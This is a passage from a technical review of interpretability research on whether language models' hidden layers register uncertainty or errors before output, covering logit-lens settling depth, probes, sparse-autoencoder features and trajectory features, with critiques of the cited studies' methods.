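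On multiple-choice questions, the same models first moved the valid options to the top of the ranking, usually in the first half of the layers, and then chose among them. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens by copying a hidden state from a question about sentiment into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the letters when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one.

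Entropy declines less regularly in real models than in the invented table. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, ran the logit lens on six models of 7 to 21 billion parameters and found that entropy rises with depth and then falls. Hu also measured each token's settling layer, the earliest layer from which the leading guess stays the same as the final one. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B.

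Late settling is normal in ordinary text, so it cannot by itself be a sign of doubt. Hu did not compare right and wrong answers, but cites work by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, in which accuracy rose with the share of tokens still being revised in late layers. If slow settling always meant doubt, we would expect accuracy to fall as that share rose.

Neighbouring layers also partly cancel each other's updates. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity between one layer's update and the next was about −0.2. If the two updates have equal length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, where Brothers and colleagues saw such smooth refinement, so GPT-2 may be unusual.

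Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. This is compatible with refinement over many layers, but it makes single layers harder to interpret. A lens may detect a feature that the next layer will remove, and a leading guess that changes back and forth may reflect routine correction rather than uncertainty.

### Timing and stability as a score

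Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, built a confidence score on the idea that a sure token emerges early and stays put. They first tried to measure how far each layer's decoded distribution was from the output, but the curves for individual tokens were too irregular. Instead, they compare the hidden states directly, using the cosine similarity s(l) between the state after layer l and the state after the last layer, L. The score works as follows:

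1. Compute s(l) at every layer for each token of the answer, and smooth the curve.
2. Find the layer τ, from layer 10 onwards, at which the curve bends most sharply.
3. Compute stability, which is 1 minus the variance of s up to layer τ.
4. Compute convergence, which is the average rise in s per layer from τ to L.
5. Average stability and convergence for each token, then add up the tokens' scores, weighted by how much attention one chosen attention head pays to each token.

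The method needs only one answer and no training on right and wrong examples. On Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it had a higher AUROC than six other methods in all 24 combinations of model and question-answering dataset. With the 8B Llama model, its AUROC was 0.837 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 0.700 on NewsQA, compared with 0.751 and 0.664 for semantic entropy.

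It is less clear that the timing of the token explains these results. When Bu and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a plain average, the AUROC on Natural Questions fell from 0.837 to 0.685, below that of semantic entropy. The method's two components, stability and convergence, are also weak on their own. With the same model on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, they scored 0.525 and 0.526, both close to guessing, while the full method scored 0.732. Bu and colleagues say this is because the components complement each other, which is possible, but the jump is large and they don't show which errors each one corrects.

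The convergence component also has an odd property. In an average of successive rises, all the middle terms cancel, and s(L) is always 1 because it compares the last state with itself. The formula therefore reduces to

convergence = (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

In a 32-layer model with τ at layer 20, a token whose state is already close to its final form, with s(τ) = 0.9, gets a convergence of 0.008. A token that is still far away, with s(τ) = 0.4, gets 0.05, which counts as more confident. The component gives higher scores to tokens whose states move further toward their final form after τ, so the method's good results only weakly support the claim that confident answers settle sooner.

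### The kind of word

Some kinds of words settle earlier than others whether or not they are right, which is a further problem for any score that compares settling depth across a whole text. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank near layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20.

The layer at which a token emerges also depends on its position in the answer. When Pythia-6.9B gave a factual answer of three tokens, the first emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once the model has produced "New York", "City" is easy to predict. Gupta and colleagues included only correct answers in this comparison, so errors don't explain the differences in depth.

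Word type can make settling depth look like a good detector of errors even if depth can't distinguish right from wrong words of the same type. In a hypothetical set, 100 function words all settle at layer 10 and 20 of them are wrong, while 100 content words all settle at layer 20 and 60 of them are wrong. Settling depth can't separate right from wrong words within either group, but it has an AUROC of 0.71 over the whole set because wrong words are more often content words.

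In *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, Rathi (2026) found both halves of this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small 28-layer model. He applied the logit lens to 2,500 sentences and recorded the rank of the correct next token at every layer. A token counted as settled once its rank stayed the same for five consecutive layers. On average, conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 and proper nouns at layer 27.9. The correct token did not rank first at any layer for 81.4 percent of verbs, compared with 32.6 percent of determiners.

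Rathi then combined three features of each token's path into a doubt score: how steadily its rank improved, how early it entered the top 100, and how many layers it spent in the top 10. Over 32,453 tokens, the score had an AUROC of 0.815, against 0.778 for the softmax probability at the output. This gain is little evidence that the path could warn of an error, because the score uses the rank of the correct token, which a system wouldn't know while writing. Rathi also fitted the score's weights on the text he used to test it, and pooled all kinds of words in the comparison.

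Even with these advantages, the path score did much worse than the softmax probability in borderline cases. When the softmax probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.601 for the path score. Rathi therefore recommends using the path score alongside softmax confidence rather than in place of it.

In his results, 86.1 percent of the tokens that rose only in the last quarter of the layers were wrong. Those tokens had a mean softmax probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for tokens that rose smoothly and early. This difference suggests that softmax confidence can help identify the late-rising tokens, although he argues that it cannot.

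Counting reversals between layers has the same problem as measuring settling depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 corrections for a line break and 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

### Real and invented objects in image captions

Comparing words of the same kind can reduce the effect of word type. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) did this in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* with three vision-language models, which take an image as well as text. They had the models describe images whose objects human annotators had listed, and compared the names of objects in the image with the names of objects the model had made up.

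For each name, they took the tokens that ranked highest in the model's final distribution, typically the top 40. They then used the logit lens to find the combined probability of these tokens at each earlier layer. If the combined probability is 0.6 at layer 24, for example, the model has largely narrowed down the choice by then. In all three 7-billion-parameter models, the combined probability was higher for real objects than for invented ones between about layers 20 and 30.

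Both groups consist of object names, so a mix of determiners and nouns can't explain the gap. But invented objects tend to come later in a caption, which could contribute to it. They may also have a more spread-out final distribution, in which case the output would show the same doubt. Fazli and colleagues report no AUROC and no comparison with output confidence. Kim, Yoo and Oh used a stricter control, following only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and found that right and wrong answers take largely aligned paths.

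Fazli and colleagues also used the signal to reduce invented objects. Their method takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, which carries image information, and mixes it into layer 10 at each decoding step. One version mixes in a constant amount, and the other mixes in more when the probability gathers slowly. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions containing an invented object fell from 55.2 percent to 35.2 percent with the constant version and 34.0 percent with the adaptive one. With LLaVA-NeXT, it fell from 33.0 percent to 26.0 and 26.4 percent, respectively. Nearly all of the reduction came from adding image information, and adapting the amount to how quickly the probability gathered made very little difference.

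### Information from the passage

A model may also be uncertain because its source text does not contain the answer. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, look for this before the model has written anything. They measure how much a passage helps each layer to predict the tokens of the question:

I(l) = H_l(question) − H_l(question given passage)

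H_l is the average of −log2 p over the question's tokens, where p is the probability that layer l assigns to each token. If H_l is 6 bits without the passage and 5.5 bits with it, the layer has gained 0.5 bits of usable information. The score is the sum of these gains over all layers, and a low score suggests an unanswerable question or an unclear instruction.

The gain rose and fell with depth, so some layers lost information that earlier ones had made usable. This fits poorly with steady refinement, although the measure concerns the question and not the answer. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, the sum over all layers classified 74.8 percent of cases correctly, compared with 51.8 percent for a last-layer method. On Natural Questions, the figures were 55.9 and 55.2 percent. The last-layer method uses a different probing technique, so the comparison doesn't isolate the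 benefit of summing over layers.

The score also depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. On QuAC, another conversational dataset, it was between −4 and −5 without an instruction and about 0.32 with "Is this question answerable?" Under that instruction, the averages for 100 examples were 0.322 for answerable and 0.321 for unanswerable questions. With "Do you like your answer?", the averages differed by 0.184. Kim, Lamb and colleagues take such shifts as evidence that the score detects ambiguity in the prompt. But they use the logit lens and weight all layers equally, so part of the score may come from early layers, where the lens is unreliable.

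## The view that models register doubt their output does not express

A model might register that it lacks the answer and still reply confidently. Some researchers think this happens often, with the middle layers carrying a usable signal of doubt that the last layers fail to pass on. If they are right, many confident errors happen because the model fails to use this signal, and an observer could recover it from the hidden states.

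### Doubt in words and doubt in probabilities

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, its text may not show that "Canberra" and "Sydney" were almost equally probable, but the output probabilities will, without any need to examine the hidden states. The view adds to this only if a middle layer can still indicate doubt when the output probabilities strongly favor one answer, for example 0.97 for the wrong city.

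*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 20 percent chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that admits ignorance. This explains confident wording, but it doesn't imply that the output probabilities are also confident.

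*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may express little doubt even when given the chance. Llama-3.1-8B answered 62 percent of 7,021 multiple-choice exam questions correctly. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it only 9 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the remaining questions was 64 percent. A classifier that used the model's hidden states was better at choosing which answers to withhold. When it withheld 10 percent, accuracy on the rest was 66 percent.

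### A probe on the middle layers

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed in *DRIFT* that middle layers contain features related to confidence, which the last few layers discard as they prepare the hidden state for the output. In their view, this happens because predicting the next token doesn't require those features. They compare the model to a student who senses "I don't know this" in an exam but would never write it on the answer sheet.

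To test this, they had a model answer each question once and asked GPT-4o to mark the answer right or wrong. They then trained a small transformer of 4 to 30 million parameters to predict the mark from the hidden states of one middle layer. One version used only the hidden states from the question, so it could run before the model began its answer. Another also used the hidden states from the answer.

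They compared the probe with semantic entropy and with HaloScope, an earlier detector that also uses hidden states. The tests covered three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters and four question sets. The version of the probe that read the answer had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the question-only version outperformed both other methods in 8. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the version that read the answer scored 0.940 and the question-only version 0.873, compared with 0.865 for HaloScope and 0.785 for semantic entropy. The two combinations in which the answer-reading version did not rank first were both on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam on which Llama 2 and Gemma 3 were right only 15 and 27 percent of the time.

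The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers, whereas semantic entropy needs no labels and HaloScope is designed for unlabelled answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues also reported the best layer for each method in each combination, which can inflate the scores if the same questions were used to choose the layer and test it. Most importantly, they did not compare the probe with the model's own output probabilities, so the results show that middle layers contain information about errors but not that the output lacks it.

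The layer-by-layer results bear more directly on the hypothesis. For Qwen2.5-7B on WebQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, the AUROC rose to 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then gradually declined. It peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 and near layer 28 of 35 in Gemma 3, with large fluctuations along the way in Gemma 3. We would expect a decline if late layers discarded the signal, but also if they kept it in a form that is harder to read with a small probe.

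The question-only version may also not detect doubt about an answer, since it runs before there is one. It may instead respond to the topic, the difficulty of the question, or whether the model recalls anything about the subject. Bhatnagar and colleagues say the method can detect a lack of knowledge, but not errors learned from false training data or mistakes in reasoning.

### Several directions for uncertainty

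If a model had a general signal of uncertainty, a probe trained on trivia questions should also work on arithmetic. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, tested this with 16 datasets, including science questions, word problems and programming tasks. For each dataset and each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether the answer the model was about to give would be wrong. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along it, the more likely the probe rates the answer to be wrong. Cohen and colleagues call this an uncertainty direction, though the training labels record only whether answers were right.

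Using the best layer for each dataset, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B predicted correctness with 58 to 76 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. But a probe trained on one dataset often did little better than guessing on another, and the probe directions for different datasets had cosine similarities near zero. Directions transferred better between datasets of the same kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions from three sets of mathematical word problems worked on all three, and directions from sets of factual questions often transferred to one another.

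Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty. The probes' failure to transfer between datasets is good evidence against a single direction that a simple probe would find from any dataset. The near-zero cosine similarities between probes are weaker evidence, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Two probes trained on different halves of the same dataset might also have a low similarity, and without that comparison we can't tell how unusual the near-zero values are.

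Another, simpler explanation is that each probe learned what makes a question hard in its own dataset. Long calculations might predict errors in arithmetic, and obscure names might predict errors in trivia, even if the model does not represent uncertainty. This would also fit the wider transfer in *DRIFT*, where three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions. With the layer fixed, most of its question-only probes still scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on datasets they had not been trained on.

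Training can bring the directions closer together. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one dataset worked better on others after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and often to decline questions it can't answer. Adding an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and training the model to use it had a similar effect in Mistral-7B. After both kinds of training, probes worked best at earlier layers than before. Model size mattered much less. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters had almost the same average accuracy. This conflicts with what Bhatnagar and colleagues expected, which was that the gap between hidden states and output widens in larger models. Their own probe improved with size on MMLU-Pro, but its AUROC stayed flat on WebQuestions.

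The best layers were between half and three quarters of the way through the stack. Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, peaked at layer 17. Cohen and colleagues infer that information about uncertainty is most concentrated in this range, but they don't test why. One plausible reason is that early layers have not yet retrieved the facts needed for a right answer, while late layers increasingly represent the next token.

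### Features for uncertainty and features for error

Since a probe can't reveal whether the model uses the signal it finds, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the answers change. Patel and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a constant plus a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is called a feature, and its coefficient z measures how active the feature is. For Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries and each layer's dictionary has 32,768 features. Training rewards an accurate approximation but penalises the use of many features at once, so most coefficients are zero. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a language or a type of name. To switch off feature i, they subtract zᵢdᵢ from the hidden state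 and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Patel and colleagues sorted exam questions into four groups by whether the model's answer was right or wrong and whether it was confident or uncertain. They counted an answer as confident if its entropy over the four options was in the lowest quarter and as uncertain if it was in the highest quarter, and they left out the middle half.

Two comparisons then separate doubt from error. The first is between uncertain and confident right answers, which differ only in confidence. The second is between confident wrong answers and confident right answers, which differ in correctness but little or not at all in confidence. A feature that is more active only in the uncertain right answers is a pure uncertainty feature, and one that is more active only in the confident wrong answers is a pure incorrectness feature. Patel and colleagues call a feature confounded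 if it is more active in both. They selected the features on half of the questions and tested the effect of suppressing features together on the other half.

| Feature type | Number in Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of switching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | Accuracy fell by up to 10.2 percentage points from one feature |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | Accuracy changed by −0.03 points per feature on average |
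| Confounded | 102 | With a selected 55 off, accuracy rose by 1.1 points and entropy fell by 75 percent |

Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern with a smaller benefit. Switching off 39 selected confounded features raised its accuracy by 0.2 points and cut its entropy by 47 percent. In Llama, switching off the same number of random features in each layer as a control left accuracy and entropy almost unchanged.

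The pure incorrectness features complicate the view that models register doubt internally. They were more active when the model was confidently wrong, so they carried information about errors that was missing from the output. Yet 68 percent of those tested in Llama had almost no effect on accuracy when the researchers switched them off. An observer may be able to read a signal that the model does not use, so it would be misleading to describe such a feature as the model's awareness of its own mistake.

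This evidence has a weakness, because a classifier that used only the inert pure incorrectness features predicted errors little better than guessing. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 may have passed by chance. Which features count as pure incorrectness features also depends heavily on the confidence threshold. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5 percent of Llama's pure incorrectness features stayed in the category, and most of the others became confounded. They reply that the stricter threshold picks out the cleanest features, and that even these had no effect. They also note that the features might matter in tasks other than multiple choice.

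The confounded features predicted errors much better, and three of them from layer 18 did so almost as well as the output entropy. Without the confounded features, the model's probabilities became far more concentrated, which means the doubt they registered had been reaching the output. Switching them off would be a poor way to make a model more reliable. Llama still got about 37 percent of its answers wrong afterwards, and its answers showed much less sign of doubt. The small gain in accuracy also depended on screening. When the researchers selected features only because they lowered entropy, accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

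A probe can combine many weak features, so examining features one at a time may miss most of the signal. In the small model GPT-2, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that only 307 of 24,576 features at one middle layer correlated with correctness after correction for the number of tests. No single feature explained more than 6 percent of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained at least 35 percent. Suppressing individual features could therefore leave a signal spread across many features largely intact.

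### Doubt in directions the output ignores

Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave the most detailed account of how a model could register doubt without expressing it. In the March 2026 version of *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, they argued that models reliably detect questions they cannot answer, but store this information in directions that hardly affect the output probabilities.

They compared 500 simple factual questions with two sets that should produce uncertainty: 2,000 impossible questions, such as those with a false premise, and a set of difficult ones on which models were right 20 to 30 percent of the time. At each layer they averaged the hidden states for the factual questions and for the uncertain ones, and took the direction from the first average to the second:

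b = (mean of uncertain − mean of factual) / |mean of uncertain − mean of factual|

They called b the boundary vector. In Qwen2.5, the distance between the two averages grew from 0.33 at the first layer to 156 at the last. This is a raw distance, so some of the increase must come from hidden states generally growing in length. The states for uncertain questions also spread out locally in more directions than those for factual questions. Ruscio and Thompson describe this spread as two to three times as high, but it was only 1.3 to 1.6 times as high in the three language models they tabulate.

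A large difference between hidden states can have little effect on the output, because the unembedding matrix stretches some directions much more than others. For example, if a matrix multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, a difference of 20 units changes the token scores by 200 units along the first direction and by only 2 along the second. Ruscio and Thompson argued that uncertainty moves into the weakly stretched directions. When they moved hidden states in the last layers of Llama 3.2 slightly along the boundary vector, the output distribution barely changed.

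Their control experiment casts doubt on this explanation. In the late layers of both models they tested, small moves along the boundary changed the output about as much as moves in a random direction, so the output was not unusually insensitive to the direction linked to uncertainty. Large moves along that direction changed Llama's most likely token in 66 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for random directions. Some of the doubt may also have reached the output. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence was 0.024 on the difficult questions and 0.047 on the factual ones, although the two Qwen models showed almost no difference.

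The March version also reported an intervention that made the models express doubt. A linear classifier estimated from a middle layer the probability that a question belonged to the uncertain set, and the researchers added a multiple of this estimate to the score of a token such as "unsure". Refusals of uncertain questions rose from zero to 100 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and 99.75 percent in Qwen2.5 3B. But with a large enough multiple, the chosen token will get the highest score whenever the classifier gives a high estimate. The result therefore shows that a classifier can distinguish the two sets of questions, perhaps from their wording or topic, but it doesn't show that the model had detected its own ignorance and lacked only a connection to the output.

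Ruscio and Thompson blamed the training objective, which they said always pushes a model towards certainty. This holds for a single example, where the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. It doesn't hold when the same context has different continuations in the training data. If "heads" follows half the time and "tails" the other half, the average loss for a model that gives heads a probability p is

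−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. So the objective can reward an uncertain distribution, although it doesn't teach a model to write "I don't know" unless the training text does.

### When the right answer is readable but not selected

In October 2026 Ruscio and Thompson published a revision with a new title and a different claim. The March version was about whether models detect their own uncertainty, whereas the revision is about whether the right answer can be decoded from the hidden states when a model gives a wrong one, and what would make the model select the right one. The revision does not establish that a hidden "I don't know" signal fails to reach the output.

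The change brings the work closer to *HACK* (2025), which identifies errors that models make with certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Such errors need not involve any doubt. The right answer may be present in the middle layers while a wrong one scores higher at the final layer.

The revised experiments covered eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion. For each wrong answer, Ruscio and Thompson tested three methods of picking out the first token of the right answer from among difficult alternatives: the logit lens, a tuned version of it, and a trained probe. In the Qwen3 models, the logit lens succeeded for 27 to 33 percent of the wrong answers, the tuned version for 34 to 41 percent, and the probe for 25 to 28 percent. A control probe trained on randomized labels succeeded for only 12 to 14 percent, so the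 original probe had found real information. But each method missed the right token for most of the wrong answers.

They then edited the last hidden state, just before the unembedding. One edit set the support for the right token (how strongly the state pointed towards it) to its median value in a calibration set. In the eight main models, this made the right token the most likely one in 83 to 92 percent of failures. The same kind of edit to the leading wrong token worked in only 3 to 8 percent, and a random edit in less than 1 percent. The usual problem was therefore weak support for the right answer rather than unusually strong support for a wrong one. The edit requires knowing the right answer, so it can only diagnose these failures.

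Ruscio and Thompson found that the edit tended to repair a smaller share of failures when the right token was already readable than when it was not. They matched the two groups so that the right token trailed the wrong one by a similar amount. When they used the logit lens to read the token, the difference in the main models ranged from 7 to 16 percentage points.

The Qwen3 results suggest why readable failures can be harder to repair. When the gap between the right token's score and its competitor's was the same, the right token scored higher in readable failures, so its competitor must have too. Suppose the right token scores 6 and its competitor 9 in a readable failure, and they score 3 and 6 in an unreadable one. Raising the right token's score to 8 repairs only the unreadable failure. The comparison is observational, so it doesn't show that being readable makes a failure harder to repair.

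Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the model uses the readable information. When they removed the right token's direction from the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly, the token fell further behind its competitor by 1.4 to 3.5 points on the model's score scale. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The signal therefore differs from the inert features Patel and colleagues described, but part of the effect follows from the model's architecture. The residual stream carries a middle layer's contribution forward to the unembedding, so removing the part that points towards a token will tend to lower that token's score.

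They also paired prompts about the same fact where the model answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. Copying the outputs of the late feed-forward networks from the successful run into the failed one recovered the right first token in 50 to 90 percent of cases, compared with at most 10 percent when the outputs came from a successful run on another fact. These late networks therefore carry information about the specific answer. However, copying outputs from the middle layers often worked too, and each model had only 18 to 45 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that the failure occurs in the last layers.

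Even when the edit recovered the first token, most full answers remained wrong. In the eight main models, 30 to 38 percent of the edited answers were completely correct. The researchers changed only the first decoding step, and the model then continued on its own. Some first tokens can also begin more than one answer. If the right answer is "San Marino", a model that begins with "San" may still write "San Francisco".

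## Do doubtful answers take a different path through the layers?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether a language model processes doubtful answers differently from sure ones. Both treat wrong answers as doubtful. Kim and colleagues followed the probability of multiple-choice answers through the layers and found that right and wrong answers formed at the same depth. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of the path through the layers and found that it was often better than the output probability for detecting wrong answers.

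### Prediction depth

The simplest way to describe a path is to find the layer at which the model's answer stops changing. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced this measure, called prediction depth, for image classifiers. After each layer, they found the 30 training images whose hidden states were closest to a new image's and took their most common label as the layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every prediction matches the network's final answer. The networks were more often right about images with a low prediction depth, and confusing or mislabelled images tended to have a high one.

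Kim and colleagues applied the measure to five language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using the tuned lens instead of nearest neighbours. The models answered questions from 11 datasets with a single letter. At each layer, the researchers decoded the hidden state and computed a softmax over the scores of the option letters only. If the leading letters at seven successive layers are A, A, B, C, C, C and C, the prediction depth is 4. Hu measured the same quantity, the settling layer, in ordinary text, but here every answer is a letter, so differences between kinds of word cannot distort the measurement.

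### Right and wrong answers rise together

For each model, Kim and colleagues averaged the probability of the letter that ranked first at the last layer, separately for right and wrong answers. Both curves rose abruptly at the same layers and stayed high, but the curve for wrong answers levelled off at a lower probability. The distributions of prediction depth also had similar peaks, which is evidence that the averages did not hide a split between wrong answers that settled early and wrong answers that settled late. Doubt therefore affected how far the probability rose more than when it rose. By the last layer, this is a difference in MSP, which an observer can see without the hidden states.

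Wrong answers still tended to settle later, as the slow-settling view predicts, but usually not by enough to identify individual errors. Kim and colleagues list the correlation between prediction depth and wrong answers for 85 combinations of model and dataset, counting different versions of a dataset separately. They report that 97 percent of the correlations were positive and 80 percent were below 0.3, but the values they list give 95 and 68 percent. The highest was 0.48. If right and wrong answers are equally common and their depths are normally distributed with the same spread, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. The tuned lens may understate the difference in depth between right and wrong answers because it is trained to match the final output.

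The gap in depth was wider on datasets that a model handled well. Kim and colleagues measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. With four options, guessing is right 25 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 70 percent gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6. The relationship between kappa and the gap was statistically significant in two of the five models, just short of significance in a third, and not significant in the two largest. Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may learn to adapt their processing to uncertainty.

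Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model settles at layer 18 on answers it knows and at layer 22 on guesses. With a kappa of 0.2, it knows 20 percent of the answers and guesses another 20 percent correctly, so its right answers settle at layer 20 on average, 2 layers before its wrong ones. With a kappa of 0.8, it knows nearly all the answers it gets right, and the gap grows to 3.8 layers. This increase comes only from the change in the mix of known and guessed answers.

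The multiple-choice format may explain why the two curves rise together. Gupta and colleagues found that models gather the valid options before choosing among them, so a model can't choose a letter until it has gathered the letters, whether or not it can answer the question. During the choosing stage, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers.

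*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) describes a similar sequence in the attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights. It counts how many of the 28 heads in each layer of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model favour each option, including "I don't know". At the first layer, all 28 heads favour option A. Shortly before the middle of the stack, up to 25 heads favour "I don't know", but almost none do by 70 percent of the depth. This peak occurs for both right and wrong answers, so it can't be a sign of doubt about a particular answer. Right and wrong answers differ in the last third of the layers, where most heads agree on the right option when the model answers correctly, but agreement is low when it is wrong.

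### Difficult questions and free-form answers

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found no sign that models used deeper layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more reasoning steps. The experiments skipped layers and measured the effect on later computation. This result is about the difficulty of questions, which is a separate matter from how well depth predicts errors.

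Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found limited exceptions in a more controlled task. They gave models short family stories in which working out how two people were related required combining 2 to 10 relations. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of the logit lens's top guess began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. In most smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer for all lengths. This fits the suggestion that more competent models adapt more, although chain length does not directly measure doubt about the answer.

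The same experiment shows that a late change of answer need not come from doubt. Phi-4-Reasoning's middle layers ranked the right answer first for up to 50 percent of the longest stories, but its output did so for only 10 percent. The top-ranked token at the output was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained on.

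Free-form answers show a clearer difference between right and wrong. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in different wordings and compared the right answers with the wrong ones. Under the tuned lens, the probability of a right answer's first token typically rose sharply around layer 20 of 32, while a wrong answer's first token was often visible earlier. They trained a linear classifier on the token's probability at every layer, using both the logit lens and the tuned lens. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 88 percent accuracy, and with 82 to 88 percent accuracy in three other models.

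Here the wrong answers emerged early, the opposite of what the slow-settling view predicts. Part of the difference could come from the kind of word the model produced. In a sample of about 200 errors, only about half named a wrong entity, and the rest were irrelevant or expressed uncertainty. One failed answer began with "not clear", and a common word such as "not" may emerge early for reasons unrelated to doubt. The classifier's input also included the probability at the last layer, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how well that probability performs on its own.

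Gupta and colleagues excluded wrong answers that did not state a fact, and used another language model to find where each remaining wrong answer ended. When the models were right, the first token of a multi-token answer needed more layers than a single-token answer, but this difference disappeared when they were wrong. Gupta and colleagues suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort, but they did not test this explanation.

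### The path of the feed-forward updates

The lens studies all convert hidden states into token probabilities. An alternative is to measure the path itself, and *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) had already proposed doing so to judge answers without any labelled examples. Eusebi and colleagues do use labels, and they follow only the feed-forward updates, which earlier research had linked to factual recall. At the last token of the prompt, they record the update m(l) from each layer l and the running sum:

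s(l) = m(1) + m(2) + … + m(l)

The sum leaves out the embedding and the attention updates, so its endpoint, s(L), is not the last hidden state. They compute eleven features for each layer, including these three:

curvature(l) = 1 − cos(m(l−1), m(l))

update-state alignment(l) = cos(m(l), s(l−1))

cumulative coherence(l) = |s(l)| / (|m(1)| + |m(2)| + … + |m(l)|)

Curvature is 0 when two successive updates point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Alignment is positive when an update reinforces the sum so far and negative when the update opposes it. Coherence is 1 for a straight path and approaches 0 when the updates cancel out. The other features measure the relative size of each update, the share of the path already completed, and the direction of each step relative to the endpoint.

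Two invented three-layer paths in two dimensions show how the features work:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) | (4, 0), (0, 6), (0, −3) |
| Endpoint | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Curvature at layers 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Alignment at layers 2 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 0 and −0.83 |
| Coherence at layer 3 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/13 = 0.38 |

Both paths end 5 units from the start, but path A is 7 units long and path B is 13. At layer 3 of path B, the sum so far is (4, 6) and the update is (0, −3), so the alignment is −18 / (3 × 7.21) = −0.83. The endpoint alone does not show that path B overshot and turned back.

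A logistic regression then estimates the probability of an error from the features and from each feature multiplied by the MSP. These products let a sharp turn count for more when the model is confident. Two of the eleven features are numerically identical, so each layer has ten distinct values. With the products included, the regression has 640 inputs for a 32-layer model. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero. Eusebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every combination of model and task.

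### Gains over the output probability

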